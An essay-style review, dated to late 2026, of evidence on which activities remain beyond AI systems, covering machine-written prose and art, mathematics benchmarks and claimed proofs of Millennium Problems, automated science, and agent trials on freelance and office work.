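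It would be risky to expect human writers' remaining advantage to last until 2056. Trained readers' preference for human prose reversed after $81 worth of extra model training. Human writers are still ahead mainly because they can do for 300 pages what machines can already do for one, and because they want to avoid the obvious. Engineers routinely work on problems like length. It is harder to know how to train a machine to want to avoid the obvious, because most readers whose ratings could guide the training seem to like obvious writing.

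### A new artistic style

Inventing a style may be harder for machines than writing a novel. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Beyond the AI paradox* reports the sceptical argument Alexei Efros made at a press conference in 2024. Efros, whose work in computer vision helped make image generators possible, thought machines could find new moves in chess and Go because the rules are fixed and the aim is clear. But he said nobody knows what will count as art in a hundred years, so he didn't expect "a computer artist, anywhere, anytime soon".

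Moon and colleagues' results support him up to a point, since a system that keeps returning to familiar clusters is unlikely to invent a new style like Cubism by accident. The fine-tuned models that beat trained writers imitated authors who had already developed their own styles. There is no good example of human artists adopting a style that originated with a machine because they admired it.

A machine may be able to carry out an open-ended search even if nobody can define the goal. Picasso and Braque couldn't have defined Cubism before they painted it. They made pictures, judged the results and tried again, and other painters decided whether to follow. A machine could generate far more candidates than they did, but it would need some way to recognise the promising ones. So far people have done most of this, by choosing pictures for experiments and rating the outputs that companies use to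 train their models.

Very few competent artists invent a style, so it is unclear whether doing so should count as a separate activity or as something the best artists occasionally achieve within painting or music. If it does count, evidence that a machine has done it will probably come late. Louis Leroy meant "Impressionist" as an insult when he reviewed the painters' exhibition in 1874, and the public took many years to accept their work. If a machine produces something equally strange in 2050, critics may well still be arguing in 2056 about whether it is a new style or a software fault. That disagreement would be enough to mean that inventing a style was no longer clearly beyond machines.

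## Tests in mathematics and science

Mathematics is easier to judge than poetry because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on the reader's taste. It also offers tests of increasing difficulty. The easiest are problems that someone has already solved, followed by problems that no one has solved. The hardest is research as a whole, in which no one specifies the problem.

### Problems with known answers

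The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get six new problems over two days and write full proofs, each worth up to seven points. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. A year later a version of Google's Gemini read the problems in ordinary English, kept to the students' time limit and scored 35, enough for gold. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the organisers certified that score. OpenAI claimed a gold-medal score in the same year, but former medallists recruited by the company marked its answers. Its model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Two of the researchers told Scientific American that this was an advance, because language models tend to make something up when they are stuck.

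FrontierMath is much harder. The research organisation Epoch AI had mathematicians write hundreds of problems with answers that a program can check, such as a very large whole number. Around the time of GPT-5, in 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its recorded attempts and found that systems had solved 165 of 290 problems at least once. It estimated that the models of the day would solve fewer than 70% even with more attempts. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, are research-level, and the best system solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

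The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Errors in the problems may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but they can't explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

A bigger weakness is that a machine can sometimes guess the right number without being able to prove it. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, required complete proofs for ten research-level problems that specialists had already solved. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

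### Unfamiliar puzzles

These tests all reward knowledge of mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 so that specialist knowledge would be of little use. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by experimenting and then reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The score also depends on efficiency, measured for each level against the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

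Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 test and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another.

Both versions used the same games but different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows too long. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Even with the reasoning setting switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness.

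The standard harness is the right one for comparing models because it tests them all under the same conditions. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did this too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company had already tripled its scores in July by enabling retained reasoning and condensing.

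The 99.9% figure is the relevant one for the claim that no human activity will still be clearly beyond machines in thirty years, because the claim requires only that some machine can do the activity, and the people in the trial could remember their own moves. On OpenAI's harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run its own programs, including a maze solver, but the people had no computer to program, so the comparison is poor.

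At the end of 2025, the best commercial systems still scored far below people on the previous ARC test, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* counted this among the more durable human advantages. Nine months later, Astra had nearly completed the next version of the test. ARC Prize does not conclude that Astra is an AGI. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

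### Unsolved problems

A machine can't have copied the answer to a problem nobody has solved, but it is easy to be wrong about which problems those are. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

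The other difficulty is checking the proofs, which can take experts months. AI companies therefore often supply a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. This removes the need to trust the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that somebody must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

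Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a systematic test that Epoch and Bloom built using Lean. From 652 unsolved problems, Bloom chose 68 that he considered both difficult and important. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. It can use mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but not the internet.

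GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Astra solved the first two problems on every attempt, but the other three on only a third to a half of attempts.

Two out of 68 is a low score, but a competent mathematician given three days on each problem would almost certainly solve none, because everyone who had tried these problems had failed. The test also requires proofs written in Lean, which mathematicians seldom produce. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions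 from one source or another, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The large results of autumn 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by the summer of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. One of the other six concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that smooth motion can break down. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model had worked on the proof for 88 hours, and a model then took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checkable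 proofs.

In OpenAI's proof, an outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. Three days later the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but promised an unhurried review. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

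On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant, so these numbers don't give a success rate. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

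Later that month OpenAI announced that a model had proved half of another Millennium Problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the proof is supposed to put the theory on a firm mathematical footing. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, and accepted the result on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the written proof is 1,147 pages long and still unpublished, and the five physicists "do not claim to fully understand" it. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

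The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the standard formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below any given number has the smallest possible error. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper.

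The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The formal statement of the hypothesis was part of Lean's standard library before Alpöge used it, and specialists had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched the one in the library, and several checking programs written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Alpöge's colleagues have since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also checked that version, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for the written proof came from a joke by Alpöge, who apologised for it.

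| Result | Proof in Lean | Outside checks | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | Yes | Hansen's team thinks the Lean code is right but differs from the paper | Clay Institute's verdict |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October | About 42% of main results | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within days | Thorough review of most results without a Lean proof |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, October | Yes | Five physicists convened by OpenAI accept it | Published written proof |
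| Riemann hypothesis, November | Yes | Lean specialists certify statement and proof | Complete explanation; Clay Institute's verdict |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force, November | Can't yet be fully checked | None | Numerical data for a key step |

The last result in the table is from Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* makes clear that the result should count as a claim until they release the data.

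### How much of the work people did

A result counts towards the claim only if machines produced it unaided, and people contributed something to all of these. The strategy for Navier–Stokes came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain. They built a sequence of well-behaved fluid flows and combined them in an "infinite cascade" that broke down. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the total force was not smooth, and the prize problem requires it to be. The remaining step was to find a cascade that kept the force smooth, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The Yang–Mills proof also builds on earlier human work, by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s.

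Building on published work doesn't disqualify a machine, since human mathematicians do the same, but unpublished work is a different matter. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using OpenAI's software on closely related problems, and Buckmaster asked whether the company's model had learned from their drafts. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. The company had not expected to solve any of the six open Millennium Problems when it had its model attempt them all in September, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

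In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and directed Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* recounts that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he couldn't yet explain properly. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints. The result is the most impressive of the year, but it isn't the best evidence about machines working alone, because a person guided the work.

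The October manuscripts may be better evidence. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every one came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland replied that people should treat such statements as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. This is reasonable, especially as OpenAI hasn't published the prompts. But his caution concerns how the model reached the proofs, and an error-free Lean proof is valid regardless. Epoch's much smaller test doesn't have this problem, because the procedure is public and the models worked without help.

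So proving difficult new theorems is no longer clearly beyond machines. Some mathematicians go further. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them. According to New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner who often works with AI, thought in October that a proof couldn't be expected before 2050.

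### Research from start to finish

In most sciences a researcher also needs evidence from the physical world. Machines have been gathering some of this evidence for longer than people tend to realise. A robot called Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. But Adam worked in one narrow field and relied on background knowledge that people had written out in logic.

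Systems that only make predictions have had much wider effects. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and a public database now offers more than 200 million predicted structures. King doesn't regard this as automated science, because people chose the question, the data and the measure of success. He expects machines to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050 and thinks progress is ahead of schedule. He helped to build Adam, so he isn't a neutral judge. Even so, he thinks people are still better at practical laboratory work and at telling important questions from those that are merely solvable.

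Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol came out much the same. Two projects are a very small sample, and people who have answered a question themselves may be hard on a different answer, though they are also well placed to see what is wrong with it. The trial suggests that in July 2026 agents could carry out a study but not produce one that specialists would accept.

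Company announcements are harder to use as evidence. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, the group may have made the important observation. To find out what a machine contributed, we would need a full record of what people told it, and companies seldom provide one when they announce a discovery.

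### Choosing questions and inventing concepts

If machines can prove theorems and run experiments, people may still have to decide which questions are worth asking, invent new concepts and judge which results matter. Klainerman made a similar distinction when he contrasted Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations with Galois's theory. King calls inventing concepts an unresolved problem that researchers were already working on in the 1970s.

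A mathematician writing in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* gives the example of compressed sensing, a technique from the mid-2000s that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. He believes current AI would not have known how to ask the questions that its inventors had to ask. He may be right, but this is a guess that nobody has tested. Researchers could run a similar test by training a model only on texts from before 2004 and seeing whether it came up with the idea. If it did, that would be strong evidence that machines can ask such questions, but a failure would show very little, because almost none of the mathematicians alive in 2003 came up with the idea either.

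A test can show that machines clearly lack an ability only if competent people pass it. Most mathematicians never create a theory like Galois's, but those who supervise doctoral students regularly have to suggest topics that are new, manageable and worth three years of work. Supervisors and machines could each propose topics in the same field, and other specialists could rank them without knowing which came from machines. After five years the organisers could check which topics had produced results. Machines might lose badly, and if they kept losing, informed people would have good reason to agree that machines can't choose research questions.

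The evidence so far doesn't support that verdict. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, came up with some of the questions answered in OpenAI's manuscripts, because the questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. If they are right, a machine has already chosen some questions that specialists find interesting, though nobody knows how many dull ones were rejected, or whether a person rejected them.

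Great concepts are too rare for a trial of this kind, and recognition can be slow. Galois died in 1832, and his main work wasn't published until 1846. A long record could still settle the question. If by 2056 machines had written most of the world's proofs for twenty years, but every new concept mathematicians adopted during those years came from a person, that would be hard to explain unless machines lacked the ability. If even a few of the concepts came from machines, or if nobody could tell who had thought of them first, the activity would be contested.

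Some critics think even the successes don't count. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. On that definition, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis yet. But the definition doesn't rule out a machine proving it, since a machine might also write the explanation. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

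Machines are visibly weak at explaining, an ability that a trial can measure. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Others found the manuscripts uneven, and one noticed that those he looked at were better at citing earlier work. Rubinstein is writing an account of the ideas behind the Riemann proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, with several steps still to be proved in a form that researchers can readily follow. A fair trial would give one group of graduate students a machine's explanation of a difficult new proof and another group a good lecturer's, then examine both. In 2026 the lecturer's students would probably do better.

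## Trials of machines on whole paid jobs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that works through many steps without further instructions. Agents can carry out a research project and still produce a result that specialists reject. The same problem arises in much other paid work. A machine may do most of a job's tasks well without being able to do the whole job.

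A machine can already do some of the work of a bookkeeper at a small building firm, such as sorting receipts, filling in a spreadsheet and drafting a polite reminder to a customer who hasn't paid. The bookkeeper also has to work out what the owner means by "deal with the van", collect figures from a bank's website, an accounting program and a shoebox of papers, and start again when the owner decides to lease the van after all. She has to catch her own errors, because a mistake in March affects every later month. If the tax office finds an error first, someone has to answer for it. Tracing and correcting the error is an ability, whereas who may sign the accounts is a question of legal status, as with jurors.

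Even a low error rate adds up over a long job. Suppose a week's work consists of 30 tasks and a machine gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the machine finishes the week without a mistake only about 40% of the time. People make mistakes too, but a competent bookkeeper, for example, usually notices the serious ones before they do much harm.

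Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, point out that human applicants usually share basic abilities to perceive, reason and communicate, so employers can take these for granted and look mainly at specialist skills. A machine may know more tax law than any applicant and still misread a scanned form, so it may be able to do some of a job's tasks but not the whole job. This may be one reason why surveyed researchers expect machines to take over whole occupations much later than separate tasks.

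### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete a whole commission. It uses 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The projects range from floor plans and animated advertisements to data analysis. On average they took the professionals 29 hours and cost $633.

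An agent receives the brief and the files, then hands in its work. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the work is at least as good as the professional's version and good enough for a reasonable client to accept.

On Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and many of the failures were basic. Almost 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files, and some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best systems may now do better.

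Part of the rise came from giving agents more time and support. The first agents had only an hour per project, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. The latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work as a demanding client would. The critic helped because agents tend to overrate their work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These changes can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and scored under 4%.

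The test may be slightly unfair to machines. The evaluators know which version is the professional's, and people sometimes mark work down when they think a machine made it. A second competent freelancer wouldn't match the first on every project either, so humans would presumably score below 100%. Neither point comes close to explaining why the best agent failed on 84% of projects.

The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's attempts: a redesigned engagement ring, an advertisement for a tree-care company, and a floor plan with pictures of a new bathroom. The Center judges that none would be acceptable as finished work. GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked good, but an image generator made it, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

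Faults like this are easy to miss without opening the files in the right program. An AI system that the Center used as a judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so an automated judge can show which model is better. But its pass rates are poor evidence of how much work clients would accept.

### Work judged by professionals

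Machines score much higher on OpenAI's GDPval. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a price list. Professionals compare a machine's result with a person's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

Brand and Burnham report that the top score in February 2026 was 74%, when GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. On these tasks, professionals preferred the machine's work more than twice as often as the person's. The more recent IBTimes UK article *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 percentage points on GDPval v2, a follow-up with longer assignments. That comparison doesn't show how either model would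 do against a professional.

The standard GPT-5.2 model won or tied 71% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects. It was run at a higher reasoning setting on GDPval, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The scoring rule doesn't explain it either, because both tests count a tie with the professional as a success.

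The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks are mainly research and writing, and usually produce a document or spreadsheet. Most Remote Labor Index projects produce something to look at or listen to, and agents are bad at checking such work. Even the early agents could make an acceptable logo or sound effect, but they had much more trouble with a house whose views from different angles had to be consistent, or a game they had to play to find its faults.

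Project length is a less convincing explanation. Remote Labor Index projects took people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but within the index, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. Transcribing music is still too hard for the agents, though a skilled person can do it quickly, while they can finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours.

In both tests, the machine gets clear instructions and one chance to hand in its work, and no client changes her mind. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on clients or colleagues. A machine could get full marks on both tests and still be unable to do the bookkeeper's job. Brand and Burnham expect that if machines score highly, professionals will delegate more and spend more time checking results, rather than be replaced.

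### Finding what matters in the files

Many office workers have to find the relevant information themselves and sometimes notice a problem that nobody mentioned. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to sell it. She asked whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that both dates met the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A good adviser would have mentioned this, but one example can't show how often agents miss such problems.

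APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks take experts about two hours, and the agent has to find the right documents among files for unrelated clients and projects. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 30%. This doesn't mean that machines could do 30% of a consultant's work, because the designers revised the tasks to make them harder for models, which lowers the score. An AI system marks the answers, but it checks them against a list of facts, which is easier than judging a bathroom design.

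SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), who introduced it in November, report that the best model scored 12%. That model was Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one finance task, a mock deal to buy about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, in which the agent has to find the facts in about 2,000 files.

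Safety filters lowered some scores, but mainly in cybersecurity, biology and tests of whether models follow rules, so they don't explain the zeros in law and finance. The tasks came from 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers and so have a commercial reason to find weaknesses. The zeros in law would show that legal work of this kind is clearly beyond machines if most experienced lawyers would pass the same tasks in the eight hours that the agents had, but not if hardly any would, because the test would then simply be very hard.

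### Ratings by experienced workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, covered a much wider range of occupations by testing smaller pieces of work. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
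2. GPT-5 turned each task into specific assignments of about 150 words, including all the information needed.
3. The researchers had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, write answers of up to 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them.

The results cover more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings. A score of 7 means a manager could use the answer without changes, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. In mid-2024 the leading models scored at least 7 on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%. Mertens and colleagues project that success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues. They call this an upper bound because computing power and methods may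 improve more slowly than before.

The projection uses the lowest passing score, 7. A competent practitioner is a fairer comparison, and that is closer to an 8. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7 and just under 50% scored at least 8. The projection for 8 is 85% to 96% by 2030, only slightly lower than for 7, so the choice of score affects the forecast less than it affects the current results.

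A more important limitation is that the assignments never required opening a file, using other software or asking a colleague what she meant. The raters judged only the finished answer, so they might have passed a mistake that would come to light six months later. The models were also less reliable than most employers would accept from a person. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the best ones could reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less.

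Language models' success rates ranged from 49.8% in law to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only written work, such as reports and instructions, not physical repairs.

The pattern of improvement may matter more than the projection. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and across most groups of occupations. This suggests that machines' abilities in written work rise together, instead of each needing a separate breakthrough. If so, every kind of written work is more likely to become contested. The study can't show whether work with tools, clients or physical objects will improve at the same pace.

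The following table compares the trials. The percentages measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Trial | What the machine receives | What counts as success | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Brief and files for a project averaging 29 hours | Evaluators think a client would accept it as equal to a professional's | 15.8%, July 2026 |
| GDPval | Clear request averaging 7 hours of work | Professionals prefer it to a person's work or call it a tie | 74%, February 2026 |
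| APEX-Agents | Two-hour task among many irrelevant files | AI judge finds the required facts | 30%, February 2026 |
| GDPx | Long assignment in a simulated workplace | Agent passes the task within the time limit | 12%, November 2026 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Short written assignment with all the information | Experienced worker thinks a manager could use it unchanged | Above 70% on 90-minute tasks, third quarter of 2025 |

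### Evidence from real use

Machines can already do a lot of software work. In July 2026 one engineer supervised an AI port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Porting means converting existing software to a new language or system. This port came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, more careful code than any programmer could have typed in that time. But the engineer's supervision counts as human help, and the old program already showed what the new one had to do, so nobody had to work out what a client wanted.

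Unsupervised agents do well on shorter programming tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed 65.5% of tasks on a software engineering test, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8. The tasks include building systems and connecting them to one another. Fable 5 scored much lower on freelance projects, which fits the view that the kind of work matters more than how long it takes.

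Heavy use doesn't show that a machine can do a job alone. Generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other content, reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. OpenAI found that requests per active business user to its most advanced models rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, Newsroom America reports. An accountant who asks a chatbot 50 questions a day is still doing the accounts, and may be asking that many because the first answers were wrong.

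OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance work conducted with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The spending figures are consistent with clients paying people because machines can't finish these projects alone, but also with clients commissioning more ambitious projects now that freelancers have better tools.

Slow uptake is equally weak evidence that a job is beyond machines, because firms may hold back even when a machine could do the work. Mertens and colleagues note that giving a model the information it needs may be difficult, expensive or prohibited by regulations. A small firm might also spend more on installing a system than it would save in wages.

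Unreliability is partly a lack of ability, so a fair trial should count it. Prunty and colleagues argue that managers can cope with a system that fails in predictable situations by giving those cases to a person. If it fails unpredictably, someone has to check everything, which uses up much of the time saved. A firm that rejects a machine for this reason may have found a real weakness, but it learns nothing about the machine if it rejects it because the law requires a licensed human.

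### Office work that machines still fail

Complex visual design is the best-supported example of office work that was still clearly beyond machines in mid-2026. It includes architectural drawings with matching 3D models, product designs precise enough to manufacture, and animated advertisements. People routinely do this work for paying clients, but the best agent failed on most projects, and the evaluators in the original study agreed with one another about 94% of the time. Transcribing music and testing video games by playing them are other examples.

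Legal and financial work based on large collections of documents is probably also clearly beyond machines, though the evidence is weaker because there is no human score on the same tasks. Law has the lowest success rate in Mertens and colleagues' study as well as the zeros in GDPx. On one legal benchmark that IBTimes UK describes, a single invented citation makes the whole submission fail. That seems fair, because a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case could face serious consequences. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed this benchmark at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, but a ratio doesn't show whether either model passed often enough to be trusted.

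Many of these failures stem from agents' difficulty using ordinary software, but they are getting better at it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. If the improvement carries over to design programs, agents may soon be able to open their own floor plans and see what is wrong with them.

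These trials don't cover jobs that depend on months of contact with the same people, such as managing a project or tutoring a struggling student, so it is harder to judge how well machines would do them. Researchers could test the bookkeeper's job by giving machines and competent bookkeepers the accounts of similar small firms for a year. The owners would give vague instructions, lose receipts and change their minds as usual, and auditors would then examine the books without knowing who had kept them. A machine that did well on GDPval might still fail in the first month, or it might handle a shoebox of receipts well and make mistakes only with a less routine transaction, such as the sale of a van.

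## Physical work, sport and craft

The trials of office work involved only files and screens, but many people lift, wipe, cut and fix things for a living. Machines can already drive cars in several cities with nobody at the wheel. They have made slower progress at handling objects, as Frey and Osborne expected in 2013, so the last activity clearly beyond machines may well be manual.

### Moravec's paradox

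In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Researchers now use the term Moravec's paradox for this pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, a chess robot can choose a brilliant move more easily than it can pick up the piece.

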